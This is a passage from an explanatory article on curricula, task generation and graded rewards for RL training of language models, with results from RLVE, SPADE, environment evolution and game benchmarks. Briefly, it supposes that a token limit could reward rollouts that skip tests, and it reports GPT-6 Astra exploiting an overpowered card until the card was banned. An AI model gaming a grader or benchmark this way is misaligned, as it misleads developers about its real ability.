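| None | 25.74 | 35.91 |
| MATH (7,500 problems) | 38.89 | 52.04 |
| DeepMath-103K | 39.07 | 51.08 |
| RLVE | 37.80 | 53.52 |
| SCALER | 40.18 | 54.25 |

SCALER scored highest at both model sizes, but its 0.73-point lead over RLVE on the larger model could be partly luck, since three SCALER runs with the smaller model scored between 39.74 and 40.51. RLVE did worse than both fixed datasets on the smaller model, so adjustable difficulty doesn't guarantee better results.

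The compute wasn't equal either. All the SCALER and fixed-dataset runs on the larger model lasted 1,300 steps, but SCALER took about 960 GPU hours and each fixed dataset took fewer than 500. Most of the extra time went on generating longer responses, which by the second half of training averaged about 5,400 tokens for SCALER and 1,900 for MATH. Harder problems probably need longer answers, but a fairer comparison would give the fixed datasets the same number of GPU hours.

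In two further experiments, scores fell when Xu and colleagues picked difficulties at random and when they stopped replacing environments, which supports the design. Both models improved steadily as the number of environments rose from 8 to 64, 512 and 2,739, which agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found.

### Why a 90% threshold can work

The RLVE window moves up when the model reaches 90% accuracy, but the model does much of its training below that threshold. When a new level enters the window, the model might solve half of its problems, and it then practises that level until it solves 90% of them. The high threshold therefore still lets the model train on tasks with pass rates near 50%, which in theory give the largest updates.

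The three lower levels are the more serious drawback, because they supply three-quarters of the problems and the model has already passed them. If the accuracies on the four levels were 60%, 92%, 95% and 97%, about two-thirds of groups of 16 would contain both correct and incorrect answers, compared with nearly all groups if every level were at 50%. Dynamic sampling replaces the other groups, which requires extra rollouts.

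That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that all problems at a level are equally hard. A model that always solves 85% of the problems at a level and solves each of the rest a third of the time also has 90% accuracy, but only 15% of its groups would be mixed.

The same kind of hidden variation is a reason to set a high threshold for moving to harder levels. An accuracy of 50% could mean that the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, as happened with some of Prakash and Buvanesh's path-finding puzzles. Moving that model to a harder level would leave the gap in its skills. At 90% accuracy, any such gap has to be small. Keeping some easier levels in the window may also help prevent forgetting.

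None of this shows that 90% is the best threshold. Zeng and colleagues' main experiments compare a moving window with fixed ranges, not 90% with another threshold such as 60%. SCALER's results don't settle this either, because the paper's list of settings omits the target accuracy. Beliaev's experiments with partial solutions showed little difference between mid-range targets, so the exact number may matter less than raising the difficulty as the model improves.

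### When a harder level needs no new skill

Raising a difficulty setting doesn't always give the model something new to learn. Suppose a designer builds an environment around the task of fixing a leap-day bug in a function. Increasing the number of dates the function has to process makes the task longer, but the same fix still works. A setting that added time zones at one level and daylight saving at the next would require new knowledge each time.

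Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, tested this difference with logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives the model some facts and rules, such as "If Alice is a cat, then Alice is a mammal", and asks which of several statements follows from them. One setting controls the depth of the proof, or how many steps it takes. Another controls what kinds of rule can appear, starting with only "if–then" and adding "and", "not", "or" and "for all" in turn.

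They measured how many training steps a model needed to reach 90% accuracy at each depth. The number of steps grew in proportion to depth^γ, where γ was 1.05 for the simplest rules and 2.60 for the richest. Doubling the depth therefore roughly doubled the training needed with the simplest rules and multiplied it by about six with the richest.

The kinds of rule used in training also affected how much models improved on other tasks. On eight outside tests of mathematics and general reasoning, models trained on the richest rules kept improving throughout training and gained up to 10.66 points on average, while those trained on simpler rules soon stopped improving. Longer proofs took more training, so greater depth has some value, but a designer would probably do better to add new kinds of rule at higher levels than to rely on length alone.

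It can be hard to tell whether a new level is harder. For example, one environment in SCALER produces a list of two numbers at both level 2 and level 3. Li and colleagues surveyed environments and found well-developed methods for checking that an environment is correct, but much less research on measuring its complexity or diversity.

Problem size also has a limit. Xu and colleagues set the highest level of each environment at the largest problem that fits in the prompt and that the reference solution can solve within the time limit. In the example with the repeated level, that problem is a list of 318 numbers. A model that masters lists of that length has saturated the environment, even though the generator can keep making new lists indefinitely.

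### Work without a difficulty setting

Most real work lacks the obvious measure of size that sorting and Sudoku have. Hugging Face's *Ecom-RLVE* describes an attempt to apply RLVE to online shopping. Its eight environments cover jobs such as filling a cart, returning an item and finding a substitute for something out of stock. The model searches a catalogue of 2 million products and talks to a simulated customer, and a program checks the result.

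There is no single measure of size here, so one difficulty number controls 12 aspects of the task. The table shows three of them.

| Aspect of the task | Level 0 | Level 6 | Level 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements the customer has | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| How often the customer leaves one out | 5% | 70% | about 80% |
| Items that sell out during the conversation | 0% | 30% | 50% |

These changes do more than lengthen the task. When the customer leaves out a requirement, the model has to notice and ask. In one level-1 conversation, a model with 8 billion parameters filled the cart correctly in three turns. In a level-8 conversation, the same model chose the wrong air-fryer filter and the wrong tank top size. The customer pointed out the mistakes, but the cart was still wrong when the conversation ended after eight turns.

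So far there is little evidence that the training works. Hugging Face reports 300 training steps, all on the cart environment, during which the model reached steadily higher difficulty levels. This shows that the difficulty can keep rising, but not that the model became better at serving real customers, who may behave differently from the language model that plays the customer in training.

Shopping suits this approach because a program can compare the cart with the order. Zeng and colleagues point out that creative writing and open-ended research have no such check, and that the difficulty of these tasks is hard to control because they lack clear structure.

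Software falls somewhere in between. Tests can grade a bug fix automatically, but the leap-day bug has no setting that makes it slightly harder. A designer could hide the relevant file among more files or make the bug report vaguer, but that would mostly make the bug harder to find. To get a bug that is harder to fix, someone has to find or write another one.

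## Generating harder tasks during training

When a type of task has no difficulty setting, a developer can have another program write harder tasks. In *co-evolution*, a generator produces new tasks while a model learns to solve them, and the model's results influence which tasks come next. The generator's reward is hard to design, because it will produce trivial tasks if it is rewarded whenever the model succeeds and impossible ones if it is rewarded whenever the model fails.

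### Walkers and mazes

The idea is older than RL for language models. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground. POET starts with one flat course and one untrained walker, then repeats three steps:

1. It makes new courses by randomly changing existing ones.
2. It trains each walker on its own course.
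3. It tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a walker when another one does better there.

POET counts a course as solved at a score of 230. It keeps a new course only if a current walker scores between 50 and 300 on it, which screens out courses that seem too hard or too easy.

Some of the obstacle courses that POET generated and solved were too hard to learn directly. Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three of them, five times each, and the best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. Walkers lost 100 points for falling over, so these learned to stop in front of the obstacles. POET's walkers, which had practised on easier courses, scored above 230 on all three.

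Someone still had to pick the limits of 50 and 300 by hand. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a reward for the generator. In its method, PAIRED, the generator designs mazes. A learner attempts each maze, and so does a rival allied with the generator. The generator's reward is the *regret*, the rival's score minus the learner's.

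Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 point minus 0.01 per step, and failing earns 0.

| Maze | Rival | Learner | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reach the goal in 20 steps | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Walls completely surround the goal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The rival needs 40 steps and the learner fails | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

The generator gets no reward for a maze that the learner has mastered or one that nobody can solve. A generator rewarded only for the learner's failures would get as much reward for an unsolvable maze as for a solvable one that the learner fails, and in practice such generators do build mazes with unreachable goals.

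Regret is also highest for the easiest maze that the learner still fails. If the rival could finish the third maze in 20 steps instead of 40, the regret would rise to 0.8. Once the learner can solve such mazes, the generator has to make harder ones to get any reward.

Dennis and colleagues tested the learners on mazes designed by people. Learners trained with PAIRED solved two of the hardest mazes in 40% and 18% of trials. Learners trained against a generator that was trained only to make them fail solved the same two in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained on random mazes solved neither.

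In practice, PAIRED measures regret as the rival's best score over several attempts minus the learner's average score. It therefore rewards mazes that produce mixed results, even when the rival is no better than the learner. With pass/fail scores and eight attempts each, two equally able agents would produce an average regret of 0.65 on a maze that each solves 26% of the time, and less on easier or harder mazes.

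An impossible maze and a solvable maze that is too hard for the rival both give zero regret, so the rival's ability limits how difficult the mazes can become.

### Self-play and problem-setters

Board games offer a simpler way to match difficulty to ability. In *self-play*, a program plays against a copy of itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so the games stay close.

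A mathematics problem has no opponent, so language-model versions of self-play use a problem-setter instead. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems from 2025. Absolute Zero uses one model to both set and solve reasoning tasks, and checks them by running code. R-Zero alternates between training two separate models, a "Challenger" and a "Solver".

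Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, give an explicit rule for rewarding the setter. One model writes a batch of variations on a task, such as a request that requires particular software tools, and a second model attempts them. If the second model solves a share p̂ of the batch, the setter's reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

where β controls how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. If β is 10, the reward is 1 when the model solves half of the batch, 0.54 when it solves a quarter or three-quarters, and 0.08 when it solves none or all.

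This builds the 50% rule into task generation, but a filter probably affects the generated tasks more than the formula does. The setter learns by imitating its own earlier tasks, and GenEnv excludes every batch with a success rate outside 40% to 60%. It weights the remaining batches in proportion to e^R, so with β at 10, a batch at 50% counts only about 10% more than one at 40%.

The rule also bases the reward on the average over a batch, so the setter gets the full reward even if half of the variations are mastered and the rest are impossible.

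During training, the model's success rate on new tasks rose from 14% to mostly between 40% and 60%. Some of that rise must come from the model improving rather than the task setter getting better at choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The responses the tasks required also grew 49% longer, which suggests the tasks were getting harder too.

Guo and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on five tests of agent skills rose from 33.0 to 53.6. Two narrower comparisons give better evidence about the setter. GenEnv did 12.3% better than a version whose setter kept writing new tasks but never learned from the results. It also scored 0.458 on a validation set, against 0.438 for training on 3.3 times as much extra data written in advance by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. The second gap is small, but it is notable that targeted tasks from a weak model worked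 about as well as a larger supply from a strong one.

A setter that relies only on its own knowledge may eventually run out of new problems. Its ability also limits how hard the tasks can get, but only loosely, because writing a problem can be easier than solving it, as with RLVE's integrals. The setter still needs enough skill to write a valid problem with a correct checker.

### Writing whole environments

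In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a single model writes complete environments as Python programs and then trains in them. Each program tracks what has happened, responds to actions and gives rewards, so it can be a multi-turn puzzle game or a simulated database with tools for editing it.

For each environment, the model also writes a hint that gives the key idea but not the answer. It then attempts the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The regret is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it, so the model with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's rival.

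In one environment about audio, the average score was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, a regret of 0.35. In another, about optical fibres, the hint raised the average from 0 to 1, a regret of 1. The second environment rates higher by this measure, but the model trains on its attempts without the hint, and it learns nothing if those all score zero. High regret shows that the model can solve a task with a hint, but it may still be unable to start learning the task without one.

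The reward SPADE actually uses makes up for this. Regret counts for 40% of it. The other 60% depends on the model's success rate without the hint and is highest when the model wins 40% to 60% of the time.

SPADE gives the model two further sources of ideas each time it designs an environment: a passage from a collection of 15,000 documents, and earlier environments that had high regret, so it can write variations on them. Liu and colleagues removed these parts in turn, using a model with 30 billion parameters. The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science, code and reasoning puzzles.

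| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2 |
| RLVE's hand-built environments | 53.0 |
| Fixed set of environments written by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| SPADE without the documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory of earlier environments | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or any training as a designer | 40.5 |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 |

Without the documents, the designer began repeating tasks, at one point writing the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Without the memory and the designer's training, the model ended up worse than with no training.

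These scores are slightly inflated because each comes from the checkpoint that scored highest on the same eight tests. Most of SPADE's improvement came from Reasoning Gym puzzles, which resemble the games it writes. Its scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems rose by only about a point each.

Even with the full system, only about a third of the environments were at a useful difficulty by the end of training, meaning the model's success rate in them was between 20% and 80%.

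For two smaller models, regret was negative for long stretches because the hints often misled them. They still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points. SPADE treats negative regret as zero, so the success-rate part of the reward was probably guiding the designer for much of that time. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the designer can't write environments more complex than its underlying model can express.

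### Rewriting a task that is too easy or too hard

Another option is to edit existing tasks. *RLAnything* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this whenever a model's success rate on a task goes above 80% or below 20%. A second language model writes a harder or easier version, using a summary of the mistakes in the attempts so far. The system tests each new version before accepting it. A harder version has to lower the success rate but keep it above 20%, and an easier one has to raise it but keep it below 80%.

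The table shows two of the spreadsheet tasks.

| Original task | Change | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a pivot table to summarize revenue by promotion type | Add tips about which menu to use and which field goes in the columns | 0% | 12.5% |
| Copy the "Revenue" column to a new sheet | Also rename the copy "Profit" | 100% | 62.5% |

Both changes turn a task with no training signal into one that can produce mixed groups, but the evidence for the first is weak because 12.5% is only one success in eight attempts. If a task has a true pass rate of 5% and the new wording makes no difference, there is still about a 22% chance that the model fails all eight attempts at the original and then solves the new version at least once in eight attempts.

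The system also couldn't generate the second change, a new objective, by itself. Each new objective needs a new checker, so Wang and colleagues prepared alternative versions of 47 of their 230 computer tasks in advance. For the rest, the rewriting model could only add or remove tips. In a text-based household game, it could also replace the object that the player has to find.

Rewriting tasks raised the success rate from 49.6% to 52.1% on familiar kinds of computer task and from 55.6% to 60.2% in the household game. On unfamiliar tasks, the gains were only 1.3 and 1.8 points. Few of the new tasks seem to have been impossible, since stronger models solved 94% to 97% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

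### Growing new problems from unsolved ones

When a model never solves a problem, the solution still shows which skills it lacks. Lu and colleagues use this in MagicBeanStalk. The obvious approach is to give a strong model a hard problem and ask for variations, but they found that these are often shallow, with new numbers or a new story. MagicBeanStalk instead takes the problem apart and builds a new one with the same structure:

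1. Strong "teacher" models attempt the problem until one of them gets the right answer.
2. A teacher splits the problem into as many as three easier ones that cover the skills it needs, then splits those again, to a depth of three levels.
3. Weaker models attempt each problem after seeing its subproblems and their solutions. If none of them improves, the teacher tries a different split.
4. At the lowest level, a teacher writes harder variations of the subproblems.
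5. The teacher combines the new subproblems into larger ones, copying the logic of the original, until it has a complete problem.
6. The target model attempts the new problem eight times. The program keeps it if the model succeeds between one and seven times, with at least one complete solution inside the response limit.

Suppose a model can't work out how often 29 February falls on a Monday in 400 years. One subproblem might be to count the leap years, and another to find how far the weekday moves from one leap day to the next. New versions of these subproblems could use a calendar with eight-day weeks and a different leap-year rule. Combining them gives a problem that needs the same reasoning but has a different answer.

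Lu and colleagues tested both approaches on about 1,250 problems that gpt-oss-120b had failed eight times out of eight. MagicBeanStalk produced at least one usable new problem from 74.7% of them, compared with 43.8% for asking directly for variations. They also trained the model on problems that each method generated from the same set of starting problems. It averaged 69.2 on four competition tests after training on MagicBeanStalk's problems and 63.9 after training on the direct variations, which did no better than the original problems (65.3).

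In a larger experiment with eight tests, MagicBeanStalk raised the average from 61.2 to 69.8. Selecting existing problems of the right difficulty raised it to 67.0, so about two-thirds of the gain was available without writing new problems.

The gain also depends on how long the model's responses can be. Training used responses of up to 16,000 tokens. In a repeat of the test, the model improved by 8.3 points at that limit but by only 1.5 points at 32,000 tokens, so it may have learned partly to finish sooner. But on a much harder set of 47 problems, it improved by 10.9 points even at 32,000 tokens.

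The method discards any problem that none of the teachers can solve, so their ability limits how hard the problems can be. The teachers also make mistakes. Three other models checked a sample of 150 new mathematics problems and unanimously rejected the answers to 8% of them. MagicBeanStalk matches the problems to the model only once, before training, so the model will eventually saturate them unless a developer runs the whole process again.

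### Environment evolution

Fan, Yu and colleagues at Tencent (2026) argue in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* that co-evolution becomes less effective as the learner improves. The learner rarely fails, so there is less to base new tasks on, and those tasks stay close to weaknesses that the first ones happened to expose. The team instead makes tasks harder without running the learner.

This requires a definition of difficulty that doesn't mention the learner. Fan and colleagues describe a solution as a sequence of steps. Each step has a *scenario*, which is the situation the agent is in, and a *skill* that it applies there. The difficulty of a solution with *L* steps is

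D = sum over the L steps of [−log p(scenario) − log p(skill, given the scenario)]

The probabilities describe how common each scenario and skill is in the real world. An AI research agent can estimate them by searching the web.

Suppose each step of a task combines a scenario that occurs in half of comparable tasks with a skill that a quarter of the people in that scenario would need. With base-2 logarithms, the scenario adds 1 to the difficulty and the skill adds 2, so a two-step task has a difficulty of 6. Adding a third such step would raise it to 9. If one skill in the two-step task were replaced with one that only 1 in 16 people would need, the difficulty would rise from 6 to 8.

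The formula gives three ways to make a task harder. The examples apply them to the leap-day bug.

| Direction | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add steps | After fixing the function, correct the stored dates that it got wrong |
| Scenario | Make the situation less common | The package manager is broken, so the tests won't run at first |
| Skill | Require a less common technique | Only the compiled program is available, without its source code |

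### The two loops and the three verifiers

A team of AI agents makes each edit in two loops. In the planning loop, one agent lists the steps needed to solve the current environment, changes the list in one of the three directions and writes a plan for the edit. A reviewer checks the plan against written criteria and sends it back until it is good enough.

In the second loop, another agent edits the environment and keeps repairing it until it passes three verifiers:

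- The first runs the reference solution, which has to succeed.
- The second submits an empty solution, which has to fail.
- The third judges the general quality of the environment against written criteria.

During development, people also inspected the accepted environments, and whenever they found a fault the agents had missed, they added a criterion to catch it. If one of the three directions fails, the agents try the other two, and they give up on an environment only when all three fail.

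Each accepted environment becomes the starting point for the next, producing a *lineage* of increasingly hard versions. Fan and colleagues began with 500 environments, a few of which came from public collections and had passed a strict filter, and evolved each one for 15 generations.

The team tried three sizes of edit. When each edit could change only one step, the environments didn't become reliably harder, possibly because later edits partly reversed earlier ones. When an edit could change a run of consecutive steps, pass rates fell steadily to zero for three strong models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Tencent's own Hy4 preview. Unrestricted edits brought pass rates to zero sooner, but the team chose edits to consecutive steps because they were easier to control.

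They also compared the three directions using Claude Opus 5. A single edit for length lowered the pass rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for scenario and 4.0 for skill. Over 15 edits in the same direction, the average drops per edit were 4.8, 2.9 and 2.7 points, respectively. The 4.8-point figure is hard to explain, because fifteen such drops add up to 72 points, but Opus 5 had solved each starting environment at most half the time. Perhaps the average leaves out later generations that were already at zero.

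### Scheduling the generations

A model that trained on these environments in random order would fail every attempt at many of them. Fan and colleagues therefore start training at the beginning of each lineage. The model makes eight attempts at an environment and moves on to the next if it succeeds more than six times. In the first 50 training steps, this produced more mixed groups than a random order did.

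As in RLVE, a model will sometimes move on slightly early by luck, which does little harm. The scheduler also has no rule for skipping an environment, which may be worse. If an environment is faulty or too hard for the model to master, the model never reaches the rest of that lineage. SCALER avoids this by replacing environments where the model has stopped improving.

### Evolution, co-evolution and merging

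Fan and colleagues compared three ways of producing harder environments. Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments for all three, and each supplied the same number.

In the co-evolution method, the learner attempted the starting environments and Opus 5 wrote new ones based on the learner's failures. This cycle repeated every 50 training steps. The merging method took environments that the learner had failed and combined two or three into one.

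Two Qwen3.6 models were trained for 200 steps and tested every 10 steps on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table shows the highest score in each run.

| Method | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Environment evolution | 71.5% | 64.9% |
| Co-evolution | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged environments | 60.0% | 52.8% |

Environment evolution improved the two models by 14.4 and 18.0 points, and beat co-evolution by 8.6 and 9.8 points. Picking the best of about 20 tests inflates every method's score, but probably doesn't explain gaps this large.

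It is less clear why evolution won. It produces a series of gradually harder environments and a scheduler that moves the learner through them, while the version of co-evolution it was compared with has no such series. The test of the scheduler covered only the first 50 steps and didn't report benchmark scores, so it can't show how much of the final lead is due to the order of the environments.

The co-evolution method was also the team's own version, and some of their criticisms don't apply to other versions. SPADE's designer, for example, reads new documents each time, so it isn't limited to its initial scenarios. A direct comparison with SPADE would be a stronger test.

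### Can difficulty be defined without the learner?

The formula for *D* has no term for the learner, but nearly every practical decision in the project relied on some model's pass rate. The team kept a starting environment only if Claude Opus 5 solved it in at most four of eight attempts and took at least 30 turns on average. To show that the environments were getting harder, they measured the pass rates of three models rather than calculating *D*. The scheduler moves on based on the learner's own pass rate.

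The formula also has two problems as a definition of difficulty. First, it measures how rare a step is, not how hard it is. Reading an obscure file format may be easy with good documentation, while a long calculation can be difficult even though everyone knows the method. Second, it covers only one solution, so it ignores whether the task has an easier one.

The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that the order of difficulty within a lineage is much the same for different models. The agents made environments harder without running the learner, and pass rates fell for three models from different companies. Where in the lineage a learner should start, and how quickly it should move to harder environments, still depends on the learner. But a developer could save a lot of work by building the lineages once and using them to train several models.

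A model may be able to write tasks that it can't solve, since it can add one complication at a time to a task with a known solution. Claude Opus 5 wrote the environments for the training comparison, and its own pass rate on evolved environments fell to zero. But this could also mean that the instructions leave out something that the tests require. The first two verifiers wouldn't detect the omission, because the reference solution would still pass and an empty one would still fail.

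## Scores that can keep rising after a task is solved

A developer can also keep a solved task in use by changing how the grader scores it. Many tasks have better and worse solutions. A program can run faster, a delivery route can be shorter, a simulated business can earn more profit, and a model trained on a fixed compute budget can be more accurate. A grader that measures how good the solution is can give different rewards to rollouts that would all have passed.

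### Four rollouts that all pass

Suppose the date library works and the new goal is to make it read dates faster. The grader runs the tests and gives a score of 0 to any version that fails a test. Otherwise, the score is the old version's running time divided by the new version's. A score of 1.00 means no change in speed and counts as a pass, while 1.10 means the new version reads 10% more dates per second.

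Four rollouts score 1.02, 1.03, 1.05 and 1.10. The mean is 1.05 and the standard deviation is about 0.031, which gives these GRPO advantages:

| Score | Advantage with a pass/fail grader | Advantage with the graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.02 | 0 | −0.97 |
| 1.03 | 0 | −0.65 |
| 1.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.10 | 0 | +1.62 |

Speed has little effect on the update while the policy still fails sometimes. If the first version had broken a test and scored 0, the advantages would be −1.73, 0.51, 0.55 and 0.66, so the three working versions would get nearly equal credit, much as they would under a pass/fail reward. Once the failures stop, a pass/fail reward would give no signal, but the graded score starts to reward speed.

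The drawback is noise, since timing the same program twice rarely gives the same result. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.03, then about a quarter of the time, four equally fast versions would show a spread at least as wide as the one above. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, whatever caused the spread, so it magnifies small differences. Scores of 1.002, 1.003, 1.005 and 1.010 would give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table.

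The grader can time each version several times and use the average. Averaging nine timings cuts the noise by a factor of three, to 0.01. The next table shows how much of the score variance would then come from noise.

| True standard deviation between rollouts | One timing | Average of nine timings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 50% |

As the policy approaches the fastest possible program, its rollouts differ less in speed, and noise accounts for more of the difference in their scores. This can be worse than ordinary saturation, because a graded task keeps producing full-sized updates from noise even when the rollouts are equally good. Not dividing by the standard deviation of the scores, as in Dr. GRPO, would keep those updates small. The grader could also treat scores that differ by less than the noise as ties.

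### Tighter limits and repeated success

When a task has no obvious measure of quality, a developer can still make it harder by tightening limits on tokens, time or money. Suppose eight rollouts all fix the leap-day bug, using 6,000, 7,000, 9,000, 11,000, 14,000, 18,000, 25,000 and 31,000 tokens. With a limit of 12,000 tokens, four pass and four fail, so the task produces a mixed group again. Anthropic recommends tracking response time, token use and cost per task, and gives the example of a customer-service test that requires the agent to finish within ten turns.

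A tighter limit teaches the policy to use fewer tokens, which may not be the skill the designer wanted. The shortest rollouts might be the ones that skipped the other 40 tests. In Lu and colleagues' main test, most of the improvement disappeared when the limit was longer than in training. Any correct fix also needs a minimum number of tokens, so the limit can't keep falling.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, similarly scores how efficiently a model uses its actions as well as whether it finishes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in September 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize figures showing that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models by November, so a stricter standard can evidently saturate within months too.

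Another option is to require several successes in a row. Anthropic suggests using pass^k to measure this for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time. The measure can also distinguish between models with the same average score. Suppose one model always solves the same three-quarters of a benchmark's tasks, while another has a 75% chance of solving each task. Both average 75%, but their pass^3 scores are 75% and 42%.

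Pass^k is less useful as a training reward than it looks. Suppose a policy has a 95% pass rate and the developer divides each group of 24 attempts into eight sets of three, rewarding a set only if all three attempts succeed. About 71% of groups would contain both rewarded and unrewarded sets, the same share that would have mixed results if each attempt were rewarded separately. The reward for a set also doesn't show which attempt failed. Getting more signal requires making the task itself longer, for example by asking for three different calendar fixes in one rollout.

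### Choosing a scale for open-ended scores

Raw scores in units such as kilometres or seconds aren't comparable between tasks, so designers convert them to a common scale. The scale determines whether scores can still rise once a model beats the best known solution.

*SpecEvo* (2026) tests a search method on 36 optimization problems. It scores results as a ratio, where 1 matches a reference solution and anything higher beats it. *FrontierCS* (2025) measures results against both a trivial baseline and a strong human solution. Its 107 algorithm problems come from programming contests, where most had a single best answer and pass/fail grading. *FrontierCS* changed the objectives and added partial scores, but kept strict limits on time and memory so that a program can't score higher just by using more compute.

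*ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) scores each result by where it would have ranked among human contestants. Its 40 problems come from the AtCoder Heuristic Contest, a Japanese series on tasks such as routing and scheduling, for which nobody can compute the best solutions. In one problem, a program chooses some delivery requests from a large collection and plans a route that makes every pickup before its drop-off. The program gets 2 seconds of processor time per input, and a shorter route scores better. The benchmark converts each rank into a "performance" value, usually between 0 and 3,500.

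Suppose a trivial route is 1,000 km long and the best human route is 600 km. A model finds a route of 570 km and later one of 540 km.

| Scale | 570 km | 540 km |
|---|---|---|
| Human result divided by model's result | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Improvement over the trivial route, as a share of the human improvement | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Rank against the human contestants | 1st | 1st |

The first two scales still reflect the improvement, provided the designer doesn't cap them at 1. The rank doesn't change, so a benchmark based on rank has a ceiling even though its raw scores can keep rising. Imajuku and colleagues argue that their tasks allow meaningful evaluation beyond the level of the best human experts. The raw scores do allow this, but performance values can't distinguish between two systems that would both have come first.

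### Results from optimization tasks

ALE-Bench at first left models plenty of room to improve. OpenAI's o3 averaged a score of 1,044 without repeated refinement, compared with 1,260 for human contestants. It never reached 2,000 on any problem, while humans reached that score 8.5% of the time. ALE-Agent, a system that generates and refines many programs, then entered live contests. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* reports that the agent came 21st among more than 1,000 people in May 2025.

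In December 2025, Sakana AI's agent won a four-hour contest with 804 human participants, spending about $1,300. The company describes the problem as planning production with machines that make apples and machines that build those machines. The agent made nearly 4,800 calls to two language models and found a method that the problem's designers hadn't expected. However, its rating across all its contests would have placed it only 66th among active users.

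These results show that open-ended scores can track progress from below the average human to first place. They don't show how long a single task stays useful, because every contest uses a new problem. They also don't show that such tasks are good for training, since ALE-Agent improved its programs by trial and error without updating any model's weights.

Wincon's *TIS-100 Bench* (2026) is better evidence about individual tasks. TIS-100 is a puzzle game about programming a grid of tiny processors. It scores each working program on its running time in cycles and on how many processors and instructions it uses, and players have spent a decade improving their results on a public leaderboard. Wincon gave 16 models one attempt at each of 55 puzzles, with 10 to 45 minutes per attempt. The models found 133 new combinations of the three scores that no known program beat on every count. Within days,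 players used the models' programs to improve on most of these combinations.

A task can therefore stay useful long after people first solve it. But the new results came from only 18 of the 55 puzzles. On the rest, players may already have found the best possible programs, or the models may have needed more time. Three scores also leave more room for improvement than one, since only 3 of the 133 results set an outright record for cycles.

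Newer models often start from a working solution. In December 2026, EconoTimes reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* that Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific programming tasks. The agents had up to 12 hours to improve a working program before a hidden test. Counting wins over experts turns an open-ended score back into pass/fail, and that count can rise by only 14. The size of each improvement could still distinguish models after that.

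### Epoch AI's board-game benchmark

A graded score can also show whether a model improves with practice. Epoch AI tests this with Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness. It chose the game because it requires long-term planning and careful play on each turn. Few people play it, so models are also unlikely to have memorized good strategies. The model plays the opening five days of the game ten times and can keep notes between playthroughs. Its score is the number of objectives, out of 21, that it completes in the better of its last two playthroughs.

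Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that the models' scores stayed roughly flat, even over 30 playthroughs. An expert human completed 20 objectives, far more than any model. The models took too much "fatigue", the game's version of damage, which uses up the player's cards and ends the day early. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points per round, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play. They also tried few of the available decks.

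That changed within three months, when GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI, by exploiting one overpowered card. The best human player had also used the card, but Epoch AI banned it in September because it let players avoid much of the planning the test was meant to measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models average above the median human and occasionally match the best human.

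To measure learning, Epoch AI compares runs of ten playthroughs with separate runs of only two. At the time of an outside audit in July, the extra practice gave no measurable gain, and some models did worse with it. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou describes Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

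The model's weights don't change between playthroughs, so it learns through notes rather than RL. The benchmark counts objectives, which gives more information than recording a win or a loss. But the score can't go above 21, and the best human has already reached that.

### Do environments last as games do?

Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argue more broadly in *Sweatshop data is over* that interactive environments, unlike static datasets, stay valuable as models improve, much as games engage players at many skill levels. Their company, Mechanize, builds RL environments. They offer the comparison as an argument for investing in environments and don't test it.

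Interaction alone doesn't explain why games last. The leap-day task is also interactive, yet a policy can saturate it in a few updates. Chess stays difficult because opponents improve, and self-play reproduces this in training. Other games have difficulty settings, new content or scores that players can keep improving. People may also enjoy a game they have mastered, but a policy learns nothing more from a task once it has mastered it.

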